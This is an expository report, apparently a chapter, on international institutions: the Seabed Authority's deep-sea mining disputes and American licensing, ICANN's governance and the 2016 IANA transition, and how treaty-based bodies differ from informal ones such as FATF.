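These changes brought in Germany, Britain, Japan and most other industrial states. President Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention, but the Senate has never voted on either. Opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body and thought the US Navy already had the rights it needed. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to prevent the required two-thirds majority. When the Authority's members elected Italy to its Council in July 2026, Italy agreed to give up its seat if the United States joined.

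### Nauru and the two-year rule

The 1994 agreement lets a state that plans to sponsor a mine ask the Council to finish the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider an application and may approve it provisionally. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used this rule in 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which is based in Canada.

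The deadline passed in July 2023 without a mining code, and NORI did not apply. Members still disagree about whether the Council would have to approve a mine while there is no code. Nauru, which the Authority's records now list as Naoero, complained in 2026 that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

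Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reports that Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho had hoped to finish the code in 2026, partly in response to American policy. It also quotes a campaigner who counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. Negotiations will continue in 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

The Authority's members have not agreed on what makes a state the real sponsor of a mine. Nauru's contract covers areas reserved for developing countries, although a Canadian company owns the contractor. Some members think a sponsor need only regulate the company, while others want to know who controls it economically. Delegates reported in July that they had made some progress by examining who in fact holds power over the contractor.

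Revenue is another problem. Some delegates now expect the Authority to earn little from mining, yet it is supposed to help developing countries whose own mines lose business. Oceans North, an environmental group, cited a consultants' report that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The Authority could not compensate them and still have a surplus to share. If this is right, seabed mining could leave some poor countries worse off, even though the seabed is meant to be a common heritage.

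### The states asking for a moratorium

By the end of July 2026, 46 states, about a quarter of the Authority's members, supported a moratorium or "precautionary pause" on mining, including France, Germany, Brazil, Mexico, the United Kingdom and several Pacific islands. Scientists know little about life on the deep seabed. Nodules take millions of years to form, so damage to the animals that live on them may be permanent. In allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025), Palau's president says governments are writing rules "atop a foundation of scientific uncertainty".

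Nauru replies that the Convention provides no basis for a moratorium and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban. Uganda says the regulations are supposed to make mining possible, and Japan wants legal certainty for the companies that stayed within the system. Their concern has some support, since many contractors have spent much less on exploration than planned and blame the lack of mining regulations.

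The Council must adopt the code by consensus, so one determined member that supports a pause can delay adoption, and France and Germany will both have seats from January 2027. But delay offers weaker protection than a formal moratorium, because the two-year rule still allows a company to apply without a code.

### Complaints about the Secretariat

Environmental groups and some governments have accused the Secretariat of being too close to the companies it supervises. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the Authority had given mining executives information about valuable areas reserved for developing countries. Michael Lodge, then Secretary-General, had also appeared in a company's promotional video. The German government accused him in 2023 of taking sides in the negotiations over how fast to proceed. He rejected the criticism, and in 2024 the members replaced him with Carvalho, a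 Brazilian oceanographer.

Under Carvalho, the Authority has also put pressure on contractors. In January 2026, on the Council's instructions, she wrote to all 21 of them asking whether they had done anything that might breach their obligations. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) says the inquiry was largely a response to NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, another subsidiary of The Metals Company. Both companies took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international court in Hamburg.

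The older complaint persists. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that in July the members gave mining companies provisional observer status, which WWF criticised because the inquiry was still open. Delegates also negotiated important decisions in closed meetings, so observers could not check what influence the companies had. Buchanan and Keohane's standard of public justification is meant to prevent this problem.

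### Applications under American law

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced it would seek permission from the United States instead of the Authority. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in American and international waters, citing national security and dependence on rival countries for metals. The legal basis was the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 law that Congress had intended to apply only until a treaty was ready.

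The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs this scheme. In January 2026 it began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The next day The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for both in an area of about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its first application. Parts of this area overlap with areas where the subsidiary's sister companies have contracts from the Authority. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) names three other applicants and mentions reports that nine companies were in talks with the administration.

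NOAA takes several steps before a company may mine, so headlines about American approvals can be misleading. In May it certified a separate exploration application from The Metals Company, covering about 122,000 square kilometres. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains, despite its title, that this allowed the environmental review to begin but did not grant a licence. Two environmental groups sued in September, saying NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

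The commercial application was still waiting for certification in November. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) shows that NOAA's mid-December deadline was only for certification, although a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), described it as the deadline for the permit. An environmental impact statement and another round of public comments follow certification, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The Metals Company expects the permit before it commissions its offshore collection system, planned for the last quarter of 2027.

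The United States also awarded its first exploration leases in November, to a company that bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The leases are in federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

### How the Authority responded

Carvalho called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. Members repeatedly affirmed that only the Authority may regulate the international seabed, but they were more cautious about taking action. In July 2026 the Council extended NORI's exploration contract, although Greenpeace argued that data collected under the contract had helped the American application. Many governments said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

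Two days before the Council discussed the extension, the Seabed Disputes Chamber had ordered the Authority to explain its inquiry to the two companies and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. This makes the Council's caution understandable. But the contracts are the Authority's main leverage over The Metals Company, and extending one while the inquiry continued made that leverage look weak.

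Carvalho also proposed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on members' duties when someone mines outside the system. Russia and China supported this, but many others wanted more time to agree on the questions, so the Assembly put the proposal off until 2027. It also postponed a review of the whole seabed regime. The Convention requires this review every five years, but the last one took place a decade ago.

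### Whether a non-party may license mining alone

The American argument begins with the rule that a treaty binds only the states that join it. The US delegation told the Assembly in July that Part XI was a contract between its parties, and that other states could still mine under the older freedom of the high seas. A state that persistently objects to a rule of customary law while it is forming is generally exempt from it, and the United States can add that it has objected to Part XI since 1982 and issued exploration licences under its own law in 1984. American permits also claim no sovereignty over the seabed.

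The other side argues that the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed the Convention. No state voted against the 1970 declaration, almost every coastal state has joined the Convention, and Article 137 provides that "no State" may appropriate the seabed, without limiting this to parties. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the United States also treats much of the Convention as customary law. The United States says it followed the Convention's rules when it drew the limits of its continental shelf. Critics object that it keeps the rights it likes without accepting the duties attached to them.

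The American position seems stronger on the Authority's detailed rules than on the underlying principle. Rules about contracts and royalties rarely become customary law, so a non-party may not need the Authority's permission. But the United States supported the common heritage principle in 1970, and giving one company tens of thousands of square kilometres to mine looks much like appropriation, even if the permit excludes only other Americans. No court has settled the question. Carvalho's own draft included a question to the Chamber about whether non-appropriation is customary law, which suggests that the answer is less certain than her public statements imply.

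Members of the Authority have clearer obligations. Article 137 forbids them to recognise unlawful claims to the seabed or its minerals. The Metals Company's parent company is in Canada, and it relies on Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland. Both countries are members and could refuse to let their companies take part or bar the metals from their markets. Legal 500 warns of such risks under other countries' laws. These measures may give members more influence over the first mine than an advisory opinion would, because the United States would be free to ignore the opinion.

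### What early delegation gained and what it cost

Governments created the Authority before anyone could mine at a profit, and so avoided a race for territory. Members could also argue about the risks before companies had built mines and hired workers. China, Russia, India, Japan, Germany and France, some of which agree on little else, all have exploration contracts under the same rules. The Authority has also collected environmental data from contractors.

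Early agreement worked much less well for the details. Governments fought over production ceilings and technology for an industry that did not develop, then dropped those rules before anyone had used them. They now have to set limits on environmental harm before any commercial seabed mine has operated. A body created early can establish who decides and prevent private claims, but its rules for a future industry are partly guesses.

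Because the United States is not a member of the Authority, The Metals Company could apply there instead when the mining code was late. If other companies do the same, the Authority may lose royalties and control over environmental standards. Applications filed in the United States already overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, so developing countries could lose sites as well as income.

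Membership might not have stopped the United States from licensing its own miners. As a member it could have blocked the mining code in the Council, and the Convention lets any party leave on a year's notice. But if it had licensed them while still a member, it would have broken a treaty it had ratified, and other members could have taken it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer largely to bring the United States in, and that concession still benefits the industrial states that did join.

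## Internet names and numbers: ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company in California that coordinates the internet's names and numerical addresses. It has no founding treaty and no member states, yet nearly every network in the world follows its decisions about which endings internet names can have, such as .com or .org. Since the early 2000s, some governments have wanted to move this work to the UN, and others have resisted.

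### What the root is

Devices find each other on the internet by numerical addresses. People prefer names, and the domain name system translates names into addresses. When someone types www.example.org, a computer called a resolver, which usually belongs to the person's internet provider, takes three steps:

1. It asks a root server which servers are responsible for .org.
2. It asks one of those servers which server is responsible for example.org.
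3. It asks that server for the address of www.example.org.

Resolvers, the servers that look up internet names, store recent answers, so they seldom need to query a root server. But without the information root servers provide, they could not complete the rest of a lookup. All root servers publish the same file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (.org, .com, .fr and so on) and its servers. If a top-level domain is missing from this file, almost nobody can reach the names that end in it.

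Someone has to decide what goes into the file because a name should lead to the same place for everyone. If two companies ran rival versions of .bank, two customers could type the same address and reach different websites. The decisions also involve money and national pride. Whoever runs .com earns a fee on every name, and a government may care a great deal about who runs its country's domain. For two-letter country domains, ICANN follows a list from an international standards body to avoid deciding which territories are countries.

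ICANN also allocates blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries and keeps lists of technical values that internet standards rely on. Engineers call all these tasks the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

### How a private company came to run it

For many years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept most of these records with US government funding. In January 1998 he asked eight of the 12 organisations that ran root servers to copy the root zone from his computer instead of from the government contractor's. They did so, though nothing obliged them to, and American officials made him reverse the change within about a week. The operators deferred to Postel because of his personal standing, but the government that funded his work could still overrule him.

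The Clinton administration wanted the private sector to run the system. In June 1998 it published a policy paper inviting a non-profit company to take over, and ICANN incorporated in California that September. In November ICANN signed an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, and a contract for the IANA functions followed in 2000.

Under this arrangement, a company or country that wanted to change its entry in the root zone file applied to ICANN, which checked the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, then authorised the change, and Verisign, the American company that runs .com, edited the file. The US government's approval was normally a formality, but it meant that one state could in principle stop any change.

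### Contracts, dependence and voluntary adoption

ICANN's firmest powers come from private law. Companies that run domains such as .com or .shop sign contracts with ICANN, pay it fees and promise to follow its policies. The registrars that sell names to the public do the same, and pass some duties on to their customers. For instance, someone who registers another firm's trademark in .com may lose the name if a private panel rules against them, because the registration terms require them to accept its decision. ICANN can end its contract with a company that breaks the rules.

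ICANN has much less power over country domains. Many of their operators have no such contract with it, and national rules determine who may register a name.

The contracts would have little effect if networks ignored ICANN's root. Anyone can publish an alternative root, and several groups have done so, but a domain that most people cannot reach is of little use. Networks therefore use ICANN's root largely because other networks do, as with the timber labels in Krisch's account of liquid authority. Most states never delegated anything to ICANN, but their networks adopted its root and leaving it became difficult.

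ICANN makes policy by what its supporters call the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, campaigners, users and governments take part. Governments sit on a Governmental Advisory Committee, whose advice the board of directors may reject. Supporters think the model keeps technical decisions with people who understand them and makes censorship harder. Critics say it favours large firms, while governments, some of which are accountable to voters, can only advise. Under intergovernmental control, states would make the decisions and the other groups would mostly observe.

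### The World Summit on the Information Society

The UN held this summit in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil, Iran and others objected that one government had to approve changes to a system that all countries relied on. A UN working group offered four models for reform, including a new UN-linked council that would take over the American role. In September 2005 the European Union also called for more intergovernmental control, which surprised the US government.

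The United States had just given its critics an example of its influence over ICANN. In August the Commerce Department had asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans complained. Other governments also had doubts about .xxx, but only the United States had the power to authorise changes to the root.

In Tunis the governments left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting for discussion that makes no decisions. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, without agreeing what this meant, and declared that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain. The United States kept its role, which its opponents could continue to question at the Forum.

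### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN's telecommunications agency, and only its member states can vote. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. Before and during the conference, Russia and several Arab states supported proposals to give governments a larger role in managing internet names and numbers. They dropped the most far-reaching proposals, and the final treaty contained no rules on domain names.

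The conference broke down over other texts. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012), tempers rose when the chairman asked for a "sense of the room" on an internet resolution that was not part of the treaty. The next day the conference voted on whether to recognise a right of states to international telecommunication services, in which countries under sanctions had an obvious interest. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* records the opponents' argument that human rights belong to individuals, not states. The proposal passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions.

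Of the 144 states entitled to sign the new regulations, 89 signed and 55 did not. The United States, the EU countries and Japan refused, but so did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. An ITU list of signatories includes Brazil, Argentina and South Korea, so the split was not simply between democracies and autocracies.

DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reports that American officials thought the rules would encourage censorship. The Hindu reported that Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, defended them as a way to bring online services to poorer nations. The text offers only limited support for the American view. Under the regulations, states should secure their networks and limit unsolicited bulk messages, but content is explicitly excluded. *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), by the digital rights group Access Now, found that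 the proposals most threatening to an open internet had failed, but warned that other provisions might still legitimise more government control. Western governments were probably reacting more to where the negotiations seemed to be heading than to the text itself.

The regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them. The others kept the 1988 version, which left two sets of rules in force, as Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* had predicted. The majority that adopted the treaty text could not make the minority sign it, and ICANN's position did not change.

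### Snowden and the American decision to let go

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how widely the agency collected internet communications. Its targets included Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The revelations made the American claim to be a trustworthy guardian of the internet much harder to defend, even though control of the root had not helped the agency read anyone's messages, because the root zone only lists where computers can find a domain. In October the heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations called for ICANN to become less dependent on the United States.

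On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role. One of its conditions was that governments could not lead the replacement. ICANN (2016) described the change as the completion of a plan from 1998. That plan explains why the United States always expected to leave, but the Snowden disclosures probably explain the timing, since the government had renewed the contract in 2012 without announcing an end date.

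ICANN's participants spent two years on a detailed plan, and the board sent it to NTIA in March 2016. ICANN and Verisign tested the new procedure alongside the old one for 90 days. The contract expired on 1 October, and on 20 October the government released Verisign from its duty to seek approval for changes to the root. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) calls removing that step the only technical change to operations. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, now performs the IANA functions. The United States is one of many members of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee.

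### New powers over the board

The American contract had also acted as a check, because the government could in theory give the work to someone else. To replace it, new bylaws created the "Empowered Community", in which five groups share power over the board. They represent the address registries, country domains, other domains, ordinary users and governments. Together they can:

- reject ICANN's budget, strategic plan or ordinary changes to its bylaws;
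- block changes to its fundamental bylaws by withholding their approval;
- remove individual directors or the whole board;
- bring a case before an independent review panel, whose decisions are meant to be binding.

Dismissing the whole board requires four of the five groups to agree and no more than one to object. The Empowered Community is a legal entity under Californian law, so it can ask a court to enforce its rights.

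ICANN's bylaws limit governments but also protect their influence. Government officials cannot be voting directors, and the governments' committee cannot take part when the Empowered Community challenges a board decision that followed the committee's own advice. But if the committee gives advice by full consensus, the board can reject it only with a 60 per cent vote.

The groups have never dismissed the board. The threat of dismissal may be enough to restrain the board, but four groups with such different interests would find it hard to agree to dismiss it over anything less than a scandal.

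### Opposition in Congress and the courts

Republicans in Congress feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence once the United States stepped back. Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the handover, but the ban lapsed at the end of September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to extend it (Henderson 2016, *18 Years in the Making*). Stephen Miller, then an adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, claimed that the internet would fall under the influence of countries such as China and Russia.

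On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop the transfer, arguing that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent and that free speech would suffer. A federal court in Galveston, Texas, refused to block it, according to NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016), and the contract expired that night.

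Ten years later, there is little sign that the critics were right to fear censorship through the root. Governments that censor the internet do so at home, by ordering companies to block websites. It would arguably have been riskier for the United States to stay, because other governments would have had a better argument for replacing ICANN with an intergovernmental body.

### The dispute over .amazon

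In 2012 the American retailer Amazon applied to run .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its peoples, and the other Amazon countries supported them. In July 2013, weeks after the first Snowden disclosures, the United States stopped using its place on the Governmental Advisory Committee to block the objection. The committee then agreed by consensus to advise against the application, and ICANN's board rejected it in 2014.

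Amazon took the case to an independent review panel, which ruled in 2017 that the board had relied on the governments' advice without judging for itself whether there was a good public reason to refuse. The company and the eight Amazon countries held talks but did not reach an agreement. In 2019 the board allowed the application to proceed, on terms that reserved some names for the region. Brazil complained that the board had neglected the public interest.

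The board eventually disagreed with eight governments, but only after a panel had faulted it for deferring to them. Whether this counts as independence depends on the observer. To the Brazilian government, it looked as if an American company had beaten the countries of the Amazon region in a private procedure run by another American company.

Companies can win under this procedure and still gain little. A losing applicant for .africa writes in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that her side won a review but never got the domain. She adds that another applicant won its case and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied it the names it wanted. She is hardly neutral, but her complaint is serious, because a right of review matters less if a winner may recover only its costs.

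### Ukraine's request in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister. He asked it to revoke Russia's domains, help cancel the security certificates of websites using them, and shut down root servers in Russia. Ukraine also asked Europe's regional address registry to withdraw the IP addresses of its Russian members, according to CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia’s Domain to Be Revoked*.

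Two days later, ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022), refused Ukraine's request to pull Russian internet domains. He expressed sympathy but said that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) quotes him as saying that the agreed policies for country domains do not let ICANN disconnect them on its own initiative. The address registry also stayed neutral.

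Ukraine argued that Russia used the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks. But removing .ru would have cut off Russian hospitals, shops and independent journalists along with the government, and state media could have moved to other domains. Removing a country's domain because of a war would also have set a precedent, bringing similar requests in every later war and giving governments good reason to build their own roots. A 2019 Russian law already provided for a national domain name system.

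Russia's domain registry, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, quoted the refusal with approval. But the refusal is weaker evidence of ICANN's independence from Washington than it may seem, because the US government had not asked for the domains to be removed, and the country that had asked held little power over ICANN.

### The UN review and the Doha conference

The UN General Assembly finished its 20-year review of the summit on 17 December 2025 and adopted the outcome text by consensus. The text reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. According to Afnic, which runs France's domain, a compromise draft ran into trouble a few days before the deadline, and the Assembly's president had to intervene.

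According to Global Partners Digital (2025), developing countries complained that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shaped decisions affecting them. They did not win a separate intergovernmental body, but a compromise created a dialogue among governments in which all other stakeholders may also take part. The next high-level review is due in 2035.

The dispute returned to the ITU within a year. In 2026 some members again wanted to reopen the regulations, while others wanted to stop reviewing them. Arab states, with African support, had already tried in 2018 to convene another conference like the one in Dubai. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the multistakeholder model, opposed new negotiations in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) because they could repeat the split of 2012.

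The ITU's members met in Doha in November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 states attended and 158 signed the final documents, which suggests no split on the scale of Dubai. The priorities listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) do not include domain names. But the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to the internet proposals, and only authorised users can read the provisional texts.

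### Whether the lack of a treaty protected ICANN

ICANN has no member states, so governments cannot contest its decisions by withholding dues, opting out of a rule, leaving or voting to change its mandate. Opponents instead turned to other venues, such as UN conferences, the US Congress, review panels and courts. ICANN's structure also opened it to challenges from parties that seldom have standing in an organisation of states, including companies that wanted a domain and American state governments.

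The lack of a treaty therefore gave ICANN some protection, but other things probably protected it more. Until 2016 the United States defended the arrangement, and nobody could replace it without American consent. Since then the main protection has been the disruption that splitting the root would cause. Russia dislikes the present system and has prepared an alternative, yet .ru remains in ICANN's root because Russians want the rest of the world to be able to reach their websites. ICANN has also stayed out of most disputes because it has no power over what people publish. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) argues that governments now exercise power over the internet mainly through security and criminal law, while bodies such as ICANN carry on with less influence.

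Because ICANN has no treaty, it has no immunity from the law of the country where it is based. In 2020 California's attorney general urged it to block the sale of the company that runs .org to a private investment firm, and the board blocked the sale two weeks later. American victims of terrorism also went to court to seize the domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea, but they lost in 2016, when the D.C. Circuit held that seizure would harm too many other people who relied on the system.

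The US government has also become a possible opponent again. In March 2026 *ICANN’s Ultimate Demise?*, an opinion article on CircleID, criticised a plan to let a new council remove organisations from the list of root server operators. US government bodies, two of them military, run three of the 13 servers, and the author expected the Trump administration to react badly.

ICANN has yet to face an American order to remove another country's domain. If it received one, it would have to obey or fight the order in an American court. If it obeyed, the organisations that run root servers in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan would have to decide whether to publish the changed root zone file.

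## Bodies founded by treaty and bodies without one

States founded the nuclear, chemical, health and seabed bodies by treaty, but ICANN has no founding treaty. Many other international bodies also lack one. According to Biersteker et al. (2021), states have increasingly turned since the 1980s to informal organisations and to initiatives shared with private groups. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, estimate that roughly a third of operating international organisations are informal, meaning that states founded them with a document that is not legally binding.

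A body founded without a treaty can still provoke opposition, even though no parliament has to ratify it and no state has a legal duty to obey it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty and only about 40 members. Yet governments around the world change their laws to stay off its lists of countries with weak controls, and some resent it.

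### What a treaty adds

Scholars call binding agreements hard law and weaker ones soft law. They also compare how precise agreements are and how much they leave to a third party to interpret and apply. These qualities need not go together. The 1992 UN climate convention is binding but vague about how much each party must do. FATF's non-binding standards specify in detail what a bank should find out about a new customer.

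Hard law makes commitments more credible, while soft law is quicker to negotiate and restricts governments less. Soft law also suits problems that nobody understands well yet, because governments can try a rule and then change it.

The founding document also affects how a body works from day to day. These are the typical differences, though many bodies depart from them:

| | Founded by treaty | Without a treaty |
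|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Members have duties under international law | Members make political promises, which national laws or contracts may reinforce |
| Ratification | Usually necessary | Unnecessary |
| Legal personality and immunities | The treaty or an agreement with the host country grants them | National law may grant them, or a larger organisation may lend its own |
| Budget | Compulsory dues, which members can still withhold | Agreed contributions, fees or help from a host |
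| Inspection | A right of access within set limits | Access by invitation |
| Creation and change | Often years | Often months |
| Membership | Open to states that meet the treaty's terms | Existing members choose whom to invite |
| Exit | Often a notice period | A member can stop attending |
| Who can hold it to account | An assembly of members, sometimes a tribunal | Member governments, and national courts if it has no immunity |

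The value of a legal right of inspection is clearest when a government refuses to admit inspectors. If the government has accepted inspections by treaty, the refusal is itself a breach. The IAEA's Board could therefore act against North Korea in 1993 without first proving what was in the suspected waste sites.

A body without a treaty can still have legal status. Roger and Rowan point out that Canadian law recognises international organisations "whether or not established by treaty". A body without immunity has to answer to ordinary courts, as ICANN does.

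Speed is the most obvious advantage of doing without a treaty. In December 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism, but by September 2001 only a few states had ratified it. FATF adopted eight recommendations on terrorist financing seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September. But treaties are not always slow. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states negotiated a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, and it took effect that October.

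Membership of an informal body is also easy to take away. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other members of the G8, a group of leading economies, cancelled a summit in Russia and met without it. The UN could not have expelled Russia, because Russia can veto an expulsion.

### What American law requires

A government's choice of form depends partly on what it can get approved at home. American law distinguishes three kinds of international commitment:

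- A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.
- An executive agreement is just as binding under international law but does not need that majority. Congress can authorise it by ordinary law, as it did when the United States joined the WHO in 1948, or the president can rely on his own constitutional powers.
- A political commitment creates no duty under international law, and the president can make one without Congress. Since 2023 the government has had to report significant ones to Congress.

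The United States has used both binding forms in climate policy. The Senate consented to the UN climate convention in 1992. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate, which he could do partly because its emissions targets were not legally binding. On the last day of the Paris conference, American diplomats had insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the article on rich countries' targets.

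The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, not a treaty. President Trump abandoned it in 2018 and has left the Paris Agreement twice, each time without a vote in Congress. Other governments therefore have reason to prefer a treaty, but even a treaty offers limited security. In January 2026, Trump also ordered the US to withdraw from the UN climate convention, which is a treaty. The US Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president may do so alone.

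*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, notes that American policy has been moving towards non-binding agreements. Presidents have good reason to avoid treaties that need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which is very hard to get when the Senate is closely divided.

### Forms in between

The UN General Assembly can create a body by resolution, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. No state had to ratify the decision, and the programme shares the UN's legal personality and immunities. But the General Assembly can change the programme's mandate, and the programme depends on voluntary contributions for most of its money. The General Assembly also cannot oblige a state to let inspectors in, although the Security Council can, as it did with Iraq in 1991.

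National agencies can also work together directly. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, central banks and regulators agree on how much capital banks should hold. Its standards have legal force in a country only once that country adopts them, and most countries with large banks have done so. The international network of AI institutes is another such group. These networks are quick and expert, but their officials can promise only what their own agencies have the power to deliver.

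A framework convention is a treaty that states agree on in stages. They first sign a general agreement that sets out aims, regular meetings and a procedure for adding rules. They then negotiate the demanding parts as protocols, which bind only the states that join them.

The best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol required cuts two years later, and its parties have tightened them many times since.

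The same method worked less well for climate change. The 1992 convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. A few companies made most of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and they could develop substitutes, whereas nearly every part of the economy used fossil fuels. A framework convention gives states a place to negotiate, but it cannot lower the cost of the later steps.

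The order of the steps matters too. The Vienna Convention opened for signature before states had agreed on a protocol. But the WHO's pandemic agreement will not open for signature until its annex on pathogens is ready, so the dispute over the hardest part has delayed the rest of the agreement.

### Why governments choose informality

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) lists 149 informal intergovernmental organisations since 1815. Each is a group of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly, without a treaty or a secretariat. The G20 of large economies is one. Another is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It has no headquarters, and each member decides case by case whether to take part in an operation.

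Vabulas and Snidal found that 32 per cent of informal organisations dealt with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones, which are founded by treaty. They think governments want to protect their freedom of action and keep their discussions secret, especially on security. An informal group can also adapt quickly, and because it has no secretariat, it has no staff who might develop aims of their own.

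This explanation assumes that governments choose the form that best fits the problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, criticises the literature for relying on such reasoning and gives more weight to domestic politics and power. A president who faces a hostile legislature may avoid a treaty even when one would fit the problem better, and regulators may prefer an arrangement they can run themselves. If their country is powerful enough, other countries have to accept its choice.

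The Paris Agreement fits Roger's account well. Climate change was no less suited to binding targets than it had been at the time of Kyoto, but nearly 200 countries accepted a text that avoided a vote in the US Senate. Secrecy and flexibility seem to better explain why security groups are informal, since even governments with secure majorities at home often choose informality for them.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

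The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded FATF in 1989. Its small secretariat is part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris, and its members decide by consensus. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply FATF's 40 recommendations, so these standards reach more than 200 countries and territories.

FATF checks compliance through peer reviews called mutual evaluations:

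1. Officials from other countries compare a country's laws with the recommendations.
2. They visit the country to judge whether the laws work, for instance by looking at investigations and confiscated assets.
3. The members discuss and adopt the report at a meeting called the plenary.
4. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets at least a year to correct them.
5. If it makes too little progress, the plenary can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines.
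6. Once it has carried out the plan, assessors visit again to confirm this before the plenary removes it.

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024 and found in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its action plan. Côte d'Ivoire had tightened its supervision of banks, improved access to information on who owns companies, and prosecuted more money laundering. After a visit, the FATF plenary removed it from the list on 30 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

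A separate "black list" names the countries that FATF considers most dangerous to the financial system, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar, it asks only for stricter checks (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026).

FATF can also extend its rules without waiting for ratification. In October 2018 its members applied the standards to crypto-assets, and in June 2019 they added detailed requirements. One requires crypto exchanges to pass on the sender's and recipient's names when a customer transfers more than about $1,000.

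National lawmakers still had to put these rules into effect, and many were slow. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the plenary agreed on a new review of countries with important crypto sectors to speed up implementation. Having no treaty helped FATF write the rules quickly, but it did much less to get countries to apply them.

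### What a grey-listing costs

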